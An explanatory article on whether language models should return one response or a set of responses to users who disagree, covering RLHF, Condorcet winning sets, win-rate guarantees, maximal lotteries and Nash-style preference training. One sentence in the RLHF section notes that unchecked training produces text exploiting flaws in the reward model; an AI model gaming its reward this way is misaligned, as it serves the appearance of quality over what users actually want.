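# Returning several responses or one: how language models can serve users who disagree

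## What it means to return one response or several

Large language models usually answer a request with a single response, although many requests have more than one good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who asks how to sleep better. An acceptable answer could be one sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room, or a page with headings, steps for tonight, daily habits and advice on when to see a clinician. Someone awake at two in the morning may want the sentence, and someone who has slept badly for a month may want the page, but both may type the same words.

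A developer can have the model send one response and accept that some users would have preferred another, or have it send several and let each user pick. Cai and Zheng (2026) formalize the second option in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* and work out how many users a given number of responses can satisfy. Much of the vocabulary for comparing the two options comes from their paper and from the older theory of voting.

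Personal taste matters little for some requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), includes a case in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The user preferred the second response, and offering both names to choose from would have helped no one. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) also accept that one common answer may be better than personalized ones where truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

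### How a model learns from comparisons

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete responses for any prompt, and researchers call this mapping from prompts to distributions a policy. Two people who send the same prompt can get different responses from the same policy, and this happens more often when the policy spreads its probability more widely.

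Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text from the internet and fine-tune it on example conversations until it answers questions reliably. Then they collect comparisons, since people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. The person choosing may be a paid annotator or a ChatGPT user shown two answers side by side. Some people also rate how strong their preference is, but developers commonly keep only which response they preferred. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses produced 36 pairs.

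Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons in two stages. The first fits a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward r. To connect rewards with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses y and z to the same prompt,

P(y over z) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z)))

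If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so pairwise data can only reveal differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

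The second stage trains the language model itself. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the kind of response that scored well. Left unchecked, this tends to produce text that exploits flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximise

average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

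where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of drifting. The solution has a simple form: each response gets a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). With β at 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000. A moderate preference among the annotators can in this way turn into near-certainty in the output.

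### What a single reward leaves out

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and 60% of users prefer A, 40% prefer B, and all are sure of their preference. Cai and Zheng use a population of this kind, with a majority somewhat above half, in one of their proofs. The Bradley–Terry formula fits it exactly if A's reward is higher than B's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. But the formula would fit just as well if everybody agreed that A was slightly better and 40% chose B by mistake. A second response would please the 40% who prefer B in the first case, but would add very little in the second.

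RLHF adopts the second reading by default. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as assuming one true reward, which human choices reflect with some noise. Anonymous comparisons cannot correct this assumption, since Shirali and colleagues show that they do not even determine the average reward across different types of user, although some improvement is possible when each comparison comes with a second one from the same person.

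In their example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest mildly prefer a medium length. With the rewards they assume, the medium summary wins about 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. A single reward fitted to evenly sampled comparisons therefore ranks it first, even though it has the lowest average reward of the three. The margin is tiny, and they built the example to make this point, but it shows that a compromise can win the comparisons without being what most users wanted.

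With three responses there may be no consistent majority view to learn at all. Take three users:

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Rewards cannot reproduce this pattern, because r(a) would have to exceed r(b), r(b) exceed r(c), and r(c) exceed r(a). If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts a 50% preference in each pair when the true figure is 67%. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a later training method, avoids this particular problem by using the preference probabilities directly.

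In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, a Condorcet winner is an alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others in head-to-head comparison. A is the Condorcet winner in the 60/40 population. The three users above have no Condorcet winner because their preferences form a majority cycle. Conitzer and colleagues give a cycle with 23 voters in which three established voting rules put three different alternatives first, so the "best" single response there depends on which rule someone chose beforehand.

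Two responses do better than one in the three-user cycle. If the model returns a and b, only user 3 prefers c to both. The pair is therefore a Condorcet winning set, which means that no majority of users prefers an outside response to every member of the set.

### Repeated sampling and chosen sets

Let k be the number of responses returned for one prompt. A single-output policy, such as a standard language model, produces one response per draw. Repeated sampling draws k times independently from one such policy, and Cai and Zheng call the result a product policy. A multi-output policy chooses the k responses together, so the second can depend on the first.

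In the sleep example, suppose a policy gives the short answer half the time and the long plan half the time. Two independent draws have a one in two chance of producing one of each; otherwise, the user gets the same answer twice. A multi-output policy can return one of each every time. Extra draws narrow the gap, and with five, the chance that one of the two answers is missing falls to 1 in 16.

A single response can also contain several answers. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule to pick a small representative group of answers, then listing them as bullet points in one message. That still counts as k = 1, since the user receives and judges the text as a whole. A user who wanted one clear sentence may well dislike the list.

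k also does not count every response a model generates. In rejection sampling, a training method, developers typically draw 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, keep those with the highest reward and train the model on them. Best-of-N sampling also generates and scores several responses, but it does so while the user waits and returns the top scorer without any training. Lambert notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. In both methods, one reward model scores the responses by the same standard for all users. This may improve the single response, but users with minority tastes get no particular benefit from the discarded candidates.

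The comparison here depends on whether the selection follows the individual user's wishes. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several images for each request and lets the user choose. Cai and Zheng also allow for a small auxiliary model that predicts which of the k responses a given user would pick. Each user then sees only one response, but different users can see different ones.

### When a set wins

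Cai and Zheng judge a set of responses by the one the user likes best. To compare two policies, they draw a user at random, draw a set of responses from each policy, and check which set contains the response this user prefers. A policy's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. An additional response never lowers a policy's win rate, because the user can ignore it. The measure leaves out the effort of reading and the chance of choosing badly, both of which Cai and Zheng acknowledge as limits of their framework.

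So far each user has had a fixed ranking. For users whose choices are partly random, the Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to larger groups. A user who faces a group of responses picks each one with probability proportional to exp(r). To compare a set S with a set T, pool the two and ask how likely the pick is to come from S:

P(S over T) = W(S) / (W(S) + W(T))

where W(S) is the sum of exp(r(y)) over all responses y in S, and W(T) is the same sum for T. With one response on each side this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. If k responses face a single rival and all have equal reward, the set wins with probability k/(k + 1), which is 67% for two responses and 90% for nine. For a population made up of several types of user, one averages the formula over the types.

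The Plackett–Luce formula awkwardly rewards a model for repeating a response. Suppose that A and B are equally popular, and one model returns A twice while its rival returns B once. Under Plackett–Luce the pair wins two times in three, because the formula counts each copy as a separate chance to appeal to the user. If each user has a fixed ranking instead, both copies have the same appeal and the pair wins only half the time. Fixed rankings seem to better describe reading the same text twice, but Plackett–Luce may suit draws that differ a little in wording, since a user may happen to like one version more than another.

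With fixed rankings, the set and its rival may offer the same response, which results in a tie. One convention splits such ties evenly. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning simulated environments from preferences, follows common RLHF practice and records a comparison as 0.5 when the judge likes both options equally. The other convention counts ties in favour of the set, as Cai and Zheng do for their results on rankings.

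The way ties are counted can change the win rate substantially. In the three-user example, suppose the set {a, b} is compared with the single response a. The set wins for user 2, who prefers b, and ties for users 1 and 3, for whom the best member of the set is a. Its win rate is 100% if ties count as wins and 67% if they are split evenly. Against c there are no ties, so the win rate is 67% under both conventions. Counting ties as wins makes sense for measuring whether users lose anything by receiving the set instead of the rival response. Splitting them evenly is more informative about how often users gain.

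For some results, Cai and Zheng use a variant that picks at random among all the tied copies. This gives the same result as the even split when each side holds one copy of the tied response, but if the set holds two copies and the other side holds one, the set gets two thirds of the tie. Any win rate they guarantee under this variant also holds when ties count for the set, because counting ties that way can only raise the set's score.

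## The case for several responses: a small set can satisfy most users

A majority cycle leaves a developer without a good single response, and longer cycles make the problem worse. Suppose six users rank six responses. User 1 ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, user 2 ranks them 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, and so on around the circle. Whichever response the model returns, five of the six users prefer the one just before it in the circle. With a hundred users and a hundred responses, 99 users would prefer the same alternative. Returning a second response solves most of the problem. If the model returns responses 3 and 6 in the six-user example, at most two users would prefer any particular alternative to both.

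In *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024) use this example to introduce the question of how large a Condorcet winning set, or committee, must be to guarantee that one exists in every election. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine, who introduced these sets, first raised the question in 2011 and took it further in 2015. For a language model, the voters are the users and the candidates are all the responses it could give.

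Thresholds other than one half are possible. A set is α-undominated if, for every outside response, fewer than a share α of users prefer that response to every member of the set. A Condorcet winning set is a ½-undominated set.

### Why two responses are not always enough

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine found an upper bound on the size of the set that grows slowly with the number of candidates. In head-to-head votes, some candidate always beats at least half of the others. Their procedure adds that candidate to the set, removes everyone it beats, and repeats with those who remain. Each round adds one candidate, so the set ends up with about log₂ m members, where m is the number of candidates. For an election with eight candidates, that is about three. But there are 10^1000 possible texts of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which raises the bound to 3,322 responses.

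They also showed that two candidates may be too few, by nesting one cycle inside another. Suppose a request has three kinds of answer, A, B and C, with five wordings each. A third of users rank the kinds A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Within each kind, users rank the five wordings in a cycle too, with equal numbers of users starting at each wording. This makes 15 responses and 15 types of user.

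If the model returns two wordings of B, 10 of the 15 types prefer any A answer to both. If it returns one A and one B, 8 of the 15 types prefer a different wording of A to both, namely the one just before the returned A in the cycle. This is because four fifths of users prefer that wording to the returned A, two thirds prefer every A to every B, and the two preferences are independent in this population. All other pairs fail in the same way. Geist later found a smaller example by computer, with six voters and six candidates.

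The same construction works for larger sets. For every k, there are elections in which any set of k candidates leaves out one whom nearly 2/(k + 1) of voters prefer to every member of the set. That share is nearly two thirds for k = 2 and just under half for k = 3, so the construction does not rule out winning sets of three.

### From 32 candidates to five

The first upper bound that holds for any number of candidates follows from work by Jiang, Munagala and Wang in 2020. They fill half of the k seats so that, leaving aside the quarter of voters who like those members least, fewer than 8/k of all voters prefer any given outsider. They then use a quarter of the seats for the neglected voters, which adds at most another 4/k, and continue in this way. These shares add up to 16/k, so with 32 seats, fewer than half of all voters prefer any given outsider.

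Charikar and colleagues reduced the number to six, partly by tracking how highly each voter ranks the committee, where Jiang, Munagala and Wang had used a single cut-off to divide voters into satisfied and neglected. With six candidates, their method guarantees that at most 47.7% of voters prefer any given outsider to every committee member. With five, the bound is 52.6%, which doesn't rule out a majority. *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) proved that five candidates always suffice.

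Song and colleagues' proof uses an imaginary market in which voters receive random incomes and face personal prices for the candidates. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, leave out the market and get the same bound more directly. Start with any probability distribution D over responses, and define the rank of a response a for user v as

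rank(a) = P(v prefers a to b), where b is a random draw from D

A rank of 0.9 means that this user likes a better than nine tenths of what D produces.

The proof needs a distribution D that no response beats for too many users. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, there is a distribution D_t such that at most a share 1 − t of users rank any given response above t. If t is two thirds, no response is in the top third for more than a third of users.

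We can see why by comparing D with itself. A random draw from D lands in a given user's top third at most a third of the time, so a response drawn from D is, on average, in the top third for at most a third of users. If some response does better than this average, we can move probability towards it, which makes it harder for that response to stand out, and keep adjusting. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some distribution needs no further adjustment. Every response that this distribution can produce is in the top third for as many users as any response is, so the maximum is no greater than the average, which is at most a third.

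We now draw k responses independently from D_t. We say the set covers a user if it contains a response such that every response the user likes better has a rank above t. One draw covers a given user with probability at least 1 − t, so all k draws fail with probability at most t^k. Averaged over the draws, the set therefore fails to cover at most a fraction t^k of users. At least one set does as well as this average, and the model can return it.

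Suppose that a user prefers some outside response to the whole set. Either the set does not cover this user, which is true of at most t^k of users, or the outside response has a rank above t, which is true for at most 1 − t. Together, at most

1 − t + t^k

of users can prefer the outside response. For k = 5 the best choice of t is about 0.669. The two parts are then 33.1% and 13.4%, which makes 46.5%. For k = 4 the lowest possible total is 52.8%, so the argument narrowly fails to show that four responses are enough.

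This calculation does not depend on the number of possible responses. Whether there are ten possible texts or 10^1000, five fixed responses can be enough to ensure that no other text is preferred to all five by a majority of users. For sets of responses much larger than five, independent draws become wasteful because several of them please the same users. It is better to choose a few responses first, then choose the rest for users whom those do not cover. Combining this approach with Song and colleagues' ideas gives a ceiling of about 4.91/k, which is lower than the simpler formula's once k reaches roughly 60.

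### Could three or four be enough?

Nobody knows whether five is the minimum. *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) credits Elkind, Lang and Saffidine with the conjecture that three candidates always suffice, and described it as open in February 2026. It was still open in October, when *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) reported on a computer search. Earlier searches had to fix the number of voters in advance. Zilberstein and colleagues describe an electorate by the share of voters who hold each possible ranking, so one calculation covers electorates of any size. An optimisation program then searches for the shares that make the best set of candidates as weak as possible.

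They found that a winning set of three always exists when there are at most eight candidates. In the worst eight-candidate election the program constructed, 37.5% of voters preferred an outsider to the best set of three, and the program ruled out anything above 44.4%. But a language model can write far more than eight responses, and the worst case gets worse as candidates are added. For pairs, it rises from 40% with four candidates to 50% with six and 52.4% with seven. A second version of the program partly gets around this limit by letting each candidate stand for an endless cycle of near-copies. With up to six such groups, it found no election in which more than half of voters preferred an outsider to the best set of three.

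A single election that needs four candidates would refute the conjecture. The research institute Epoch AI has set the search for one as a challenge with an automatic checker. Its page, *Condorcet Winning Sets*, lists the problem as unsolved.

Smaller sets are enough when preferences have more structure. Suppose every response can be placed on a two-dimensional map by two features, say length and formality, and each user prefers the response closest in a straight line to their ideal point. De Azevedo and Hennebelle proved in *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (August 2026) that four responses are then enough. They start from the older geometric result that, for any distribution of users on the map, there are four points such that every convex region (one without dents or holes) with more than half of the users contains at least one of the points.

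A model can return the response nearest to each of these four points. For any response outside this set, the users who prefer it to every response in the set lie in a convex region. That region cannot contain any of the four points, because the response nearest to each point is already in the set, so the region holds at most half of the users.

Four responses also suffice if people measure distance along a grid, as a taxi driver in Manhattan would. Lassota and colleagues first claimed that three were enough, but later corrected the number. De Azevedo and Hennebelle prove that three are enough in this case if the available responses are exactly the users' ideal ones.

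A single response also does better on such a map. When distances are measured in a straight line, there is always some response for which no more than two thirds of users prefer any one rival, whereas in the six-user cycle five sixths could prefer the same rival. Returning several responses therefore helps most when tastes are least orderly. Two features capture little of how texts differ, so preferences among real responses may well be less orderly than the map suggests.

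### Letting chance pick the set

So far the model has returned the same k responses every time. It can also vary them from user to user, and this improves the guarantee considerably. Cai and Zheng, adapting earlier work on elections, prove that for any population and any k there is a k-output policy that wins at least

k/(k + 1)

of comparisons against any single response, if ties count for the set. This is 67% for two responses, 75% for three and 83% for five.

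The proof uses a game between a developer, who chooses how to draw k responses, and a rival, who chooses how to draw one. Suppose first that the rival must reveal its method, which may be a fixed response or a mixture of several. The developer can then copy the rival and draw k responses independently from the same distribution. Of the k + 1 responses now drawn, at most one is the user's strict favourite, and none is if the best response came up twice. Because all the draws come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the favourite, so the rival wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

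In practice the developer has to move first, since users may compare the set with any response at all. But the game is zero-sum and has finitely many options on each side. In such a game, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, a player who can randomise loses nothing by moving first. If π is the developer's distribution over sets and σ is the rival's distribution over responses, then

max over π of min over σ of P(π wins or ties) = min over σ of max over π of P(π wins or ties)

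Copying guarantees that the right-hand side is at least k/(k + 1), so the left-hand side is too. A single π, chosen before the rival is known, therefore reaches at least k/(k + 1) against every possible rival.

The same argument works for users who choose partly at random, following the Plackett–Luce model, because each of the k + 1 draws is equally likely to be the user's pick. For k = 1, this gives an even chance against any rival, which NLHF also guarantees. Repeated sampling from a suitable single-output policy can also reach k/(k + 1), but the proof is different.

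In the three-user cycle from the previous section, a policy could return each of the three possible pairs equally often. Two of the pairs contain c, so they cannot lose to c. The third pair, {a, b}, loses to c only for user 3. So c wins one comparison in nine, much less than the one in three that the theorem allows.

The table shows what share of users may still prefer a response outside the set in the worst-case population. The proven ceilings for fixed sets come from Song and colleagues' bound, and the middle column comes from the nested cycles.

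| k | Fixed set: proven ceiling | Fixed set: nearly reached in some elections | Random set: proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Most of the gap between fixed and random sets arises because a rival response can be tailored to a fixed set but must be chosen before a random set is drawn. In the example with 15 responses, every pair has an outside response that at least 53% of users prefer to both members, but which response that is depends on the pair. If the model instead picks one of the 105 possible pairs at random for each user, a single rival response has to compete against all of them. The pair already contains that response 2 times in 15. Otherwise, the response competes with two others and wins a third of the time on average, because the example treats all responses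 alike. Its overall share is 13/15 × 1/3, or about 29%.

The remaining gap may be a weakness of the proofs. For five fixed responses, the nested cycles show that the worst share is at least about 33.3%, but where it falls between that and 46.5% is unknown. Charikar and colleagues conjecture in the six-candidate paper that the lower bound is exact for every k. If so, the worst share for a fixed set would be exactly twice the worst share for a random one.

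The random figures seem more relevant to a chat product that draws a new set for each user, because they describe the share of users satisfied over many conversations. The fixed figures apply if everyone should see the same options, for instance when staff have reviewed a set of answers to a sensitive question.

### Why no method can guarantee more

Cai and Zheng also prove that k/(k + 1) is the best possible guarantee. Imagine m possible responses and a population in which every ranking of them is equally common. Whichever k responses the model returns, exactly 1/(k + 1) of users prefer a given outside response to all of them. A rival that picks one of the m responses at random lands outside the set with probability 1 − k/m, so its average share is (1 − k/m)/(k + 1). At least one response must do as well as this average. Against that response, the set wins at most

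k/(k + 1) × (1 + 1/m)

of comparisons. With 1,000 possible responses and k = 3, the limit is 75.075%, which is barely above the 75% that the theorem guarantees.

Under Plackett–Luce, a single type of user is enough to show the limit. If the rival returns the response with the highest reward, no member of the set can have a larger weight than that response, so a set of k responses wins at most k/(k + 1) of comparisons. This holds even if the set contains the rival's response, because Plackett–Luce counts copies separately. The example with rankings is therefore more convincing.

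A population in which every ranking is equally common is extreme, because its users agree about nothing, not even that a fluent answer is better than a garbled one. Real populations may be much easier to serve. In the 60/40 population from the previous section, a set with both responses satisfies everybody, although the theorem guarantees only 67% for k = 2.

A high win rate can also overstate how well a set serves individual users. In the population with 1,000 responses and every ranking equally common, a set of three contains the overall favourite of only 0.3% of users. It still wins about 75% of comparisons, because the rival must offer everyone the same response or the same mixture of responses. The theorem therefore shows that a small set can please most users better than any one alternative, but most of them may still prefer a response outside the set.

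The guarantee protects sizeable minorities. Cai and Zheng point out that a policy that meets it cannot leave out any response that more than 1/(k + 1) of users like best, because a rival could return that response every time and win a larger share of users than the guarantee allows. The larger the group, the more often its favourite must appear. If 40% of users like B best and k = 4, the rival's share may not exceed 20%, so B has to be in the set at least half the time.

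### What happens with random rankings

The worst populations may be rare, so it is useful to know how fixed sets do in a typical one. Lin and colleagues assume that each user ranks the responses at random. They keep the number of users large but fixed and let the number of responses grow without limit. They think this fits applications such as RLHF, where people compare only a small part of what a model could write.

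They find a sharp threshold at 1 − 1/k. For any target share of users below it, there is with high probability a fixed set of k responses such that, against every outside response, at least that share prefers some member of the set. Above the threshold, such a set is very unlikely to exist. The best set therefore limits any outside response to about 1/k of users, or 20% for k = 5, compared with a proven worst-case ceiling of 46.5%.

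One can build a good set by dividing the users into k groups of equal size and finding, for each group, a response that all its members rank near the top. With so many responses available, each group almost certainly has one. A response outside the set may also rank that high for about 1/k of the users, but hardly any more.

No set can do much better. In any set of k responses, at least one is the favourite within that set for at least 1/k of users. Lin and colleagues show that, when responses vastly outnumber users, there is almost certainly another response that all but at most one user prefer to this favourite. Nearly all of that 1/k therefore prefer the other response to everything in the set. When k = 1, there is almost certainly a rival that nearly all users prefer to the single response.

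The result is different if the number of responses stays fixed and the number of users grows. Every ranking then becomes about equally common, as in the example that shows the limit of k/(k + 1). Whichever k responses the model returns, about 1/(k + 1) of users prefer an outside response to all of them. Lin and colleagues accept that real preferences may not follow either pattern. If users shared some standards of quality, the task would be easier for any method, including returning a single response.

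### Users who miss their favourite

All these theorems assume that users find the best response in the set and that looking for it takes no effort. If users picked from the set at random, k responses would be no better than one, and the guarantee would fall back to about one half. Experiments are needed to learn how people actually choose, and a later section discusses this, but the theory can measure the tradeoff involved in protecting against mistakes.

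Song and colleagues study a stricter requirement, in which each voter compares an outside response with their t-th favourite in the set instead of their favourite. The case t = 2 suits users who skim the responses and end up with either the best or the second best. For these users, 19 fixed responses are always enough to prevent any outside response from winning a majority, and some elections require at least five. For users who always pick their favourite, five responses are always enough, and some elections require at least three.

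Random sets lose less when every user settles for the second-best response. The copying argument still applies, except that the rival now wins if its draw is among the top two of the k + 1, which has a probability of at most 2/(k + 1). Five responses then guarantee a win rate of 67% instead of 83%, which is still better than the 50% that a single response can guarantee.

The theorems also assume complete knowledge of how users rank the possible responses, which the usual training data cannot provide. Consider two populations that choose among a, b and c. In one, half of users rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. In the other, all six rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits 50/50 in both populations. But if the model returns a and c, a third of the second population would prefer b to both, and nobody in the first would. To tell the two populations apart, a developer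 would have to ask people to choose among three or more responses, or collect several comparisons from the same person.

Even with perfect information, the search for a good set would be enormous, because a pool of only 10,000 possible responses gives about 10^20 ways to fill five places. None of these proofs involves a trained language model, and Cai and Zheng consider policies that choose whole sets impractical to train.

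## The case for one response: standard training and an even chance against any rival

Cai and Zheng give several reasons why policies that choose whole sets, though attractive in theory, would be hard to train. A policy that returns k responses from m possible ones has up to m^k possible outputs. For the 10^1000 possible 200-token texts from the previous section, that is up to 10^5000 outputs when k = 5. Existing training software works with one response at a time, so developers would have to change much of it. In the game behind the k/(k + 1) guarantee, one player returns k responses and the other returns one, so a developer who wanted to solve the game by letting models compete would need to train two different models.

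The number of possible outputs may be less of a problem than it sounds. A language model writes one token at a time rather than choosing from a list of possible texts, so a set of five 200-token answers is a text of 1,000 tokens, which current models handle easily. Learning from the user's choice is probably harder, because if a user likes the third answer best, the developer still has to decide how much credit the other four deserve.

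A jointly written set also takes longer. Independent draws can run in parallel, but if each answer depends on the earlier ones, the model must write them in order. The user then waits roughly k times as long for all k answers, although the first can appear while the model writes the rest.

Another argument for returning one response, mentioned in the first section, is that everyone should get the same answer where truth or safety should outweigh taste. The guarantee for sets works against this because it protects sizeable minorities. If a fifth of users like a flattering falsehood best, a policy that returns five responses and meets the guarantee has to include that falsehood at least one time in six.

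But a single response trained on preferences is no safer if most users prefer the falsehood, since a model trained by the methods described below would then return it every time. The argument instead supports checking responses for falsehoods before considering preferences, and a developer can do that whether the user gets one response or five.

### A game between two policies

NLHF, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, both policies respond once to the same prompt, and a random user picks the response they prefer. Each player wants to win as many of these comparisons as possible. Identical responses count as half a win for each player.

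This is the game from the previous section with k = 1, so the same copying argument shows that there is a policy p with

P(p beats q) ≥ 1/2 for every rival policy q

No single-output policy can guarantee more than an even chance, because the rival could copy it. Both players have the same task in this case, so one model can play both sides.

The three-user cycle from the first section, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a by two to one, is small enough to solve by hand. If a policy returns the three responses with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c, its win rates are

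against a: 1/2 + (p_c − p_b)/6

against b: 1/2 + (p_a − p_c)/6

against c: 1/2 + (p_b − p_a)/6

Each of these must be at least one half, so p_c must be at least p_b, p_a at least p_c, and p_b at least p_a. All three are therefore equal, and the only solution is to return each response a third of the time. An even chance against any rival is quite a modest guarantee, since each user gets their favourite in a third of conversations and their least favourite in another third.

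When the majorities differ in size, the probabilities do too. Suppose 40% of users rank the responses a, b, c, another 40% rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 20% rank them b, c, a. Then 80% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. The solution returns a and b 20% of the time each and c 60% of the time, although equally many users rank a and c first. The policy must return c this often because a would otherwise be a very strong rival, and only c beats a.

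### Maximal lotteries and Borda count

Voting theorists have known this solution since 1965 as the maximal lottery. The rule takes the majority margin for every pair of candidates and returns a probability distribution that no other distribution beats on average. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that NLHF and several of its variants approximate this rule. People may object less to a lottery here than in choosing a mayor, because a language model answers similar questions thousands of times and each response's probability becomes the share of users who receive it.

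A maximal lottery always returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, but standard RLHF may not. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue from best to worst, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because a majority ranks it first. But red wins 7 of the 10 comparisons in which it appears, while blue wins 6 and green wins 2, and a reward model fitted to all these comparisons gives red the highest reward.

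A response's Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting rule, is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn alternatives. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores, given unlimited data and a separate reward for each response. At the best fit, each response's win rate as predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula equals its actual win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so a response with a higher reward must also have a higher actual win rate.

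The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. By turning around the formula for the RLHF solution from the first section, one can read a reward off the language model itself:

r(y) = β × ln(new probability of y / starting probability of y) + a constant

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the formula fits the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO therefore raises the probability of responses in the order of their Borda scores.

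Borda scores depend on which alternatives happen to be in the data. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two and gets the higher reward. Green comes directly after red in all five rankings, much as a clumsier paraphrase of red would, and adding it gives red the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues warn that collections of model responses contain many such near-duplicates. A maximal lottery still returns blue when green is added.

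In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples with three responses, raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, however much data there is. They also looked at a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party. The Borda score put the third of the four options first, although it was each group's second or third choice. A moderate change in how often each option appeared in the comparisons put a different one first.

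One advantage of Borda scores is that they favour responses that few people strongly object to, which may be what a company wants from a chatbot. A developer who prefers majority winners may not need a new training method. Halpern and colleagues note that if several people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, reward learning ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two such contests, red one and green none. This doesn't help with a cycle, because each of the three responses then wins one contest.

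### How a model learns by playing against itself

Nobody can write down the payoffs for 10^1000 possible responses, so developers approach the solution in rounds of sampling, comparing and updating. Rosset and colleagues proposed Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) in 2024. In its exact form, the reward of a response in each round is its win rate against the current policy:

r(y) = P(y beats z), where z is a random draw from the current policy

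The update multiplies the current probability of each response by exp(r(y)/η) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A larger η makes the steps smaller.

Suppose a policy for the three-user cycle starts with 50% a, 25% b and 25% c. Against this policy, a wins 50% of comparisons, b wins 45.8% and c wins 54.2%. With η = 0.1, one update changes the probabilities to about 48% a, 16% b and 36% c. Response c gains because it beats a, which the policy returns too often. If c later becomes too common, b starts to gain, and then a does. The policy can keep circling, but the average of the policies from all rounds converges to the equal mixture.

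The practical version of DNO takes several shortcuts. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it at the software company Synopsys and ran it for three rounds. They split about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, into three parts, one for each round. The model in training wrote one or more responses to each prompt, and they added one from GPT-4o, a stronger model. An annotator model, in most runs also GPT-4o, scored all the responses against a written rubric.

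Tsai and colleagues then paired responses whose scores differed by at least a set margin, and added some pairs from earlier rounds. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, using the model from the start of the round as the reference model. The updated model wrote the responses for the next round.

Using scores departs significantly from the theory. Preferences cannot form a cycle when each response has a single score, so this version leaves out the cyclic preferences that motivated NLHF. It also ends with one selected model, whereas the theory calls for an average over all rounds. Tsai and colleagues accept that the practical method lacks the guarantees of the exact one.

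They tested the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares two models' answers. GPT-4o was both the judge and the opponent. The win rate, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct. The improved 8B model did better than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is nearly nine times as large. When open-weight models replaced GPT-4o as annotator, the gains were 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral.

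In a separate set of runs, they changed one part of the procedure at a time. Leaving out the stronger model's answers, leaving out the pairs from earlier rounds, or accepting only pairs in which the stronger model's answer won each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 percentage points. Increasing the number of responses the model wrote for each prompt from one to seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points.

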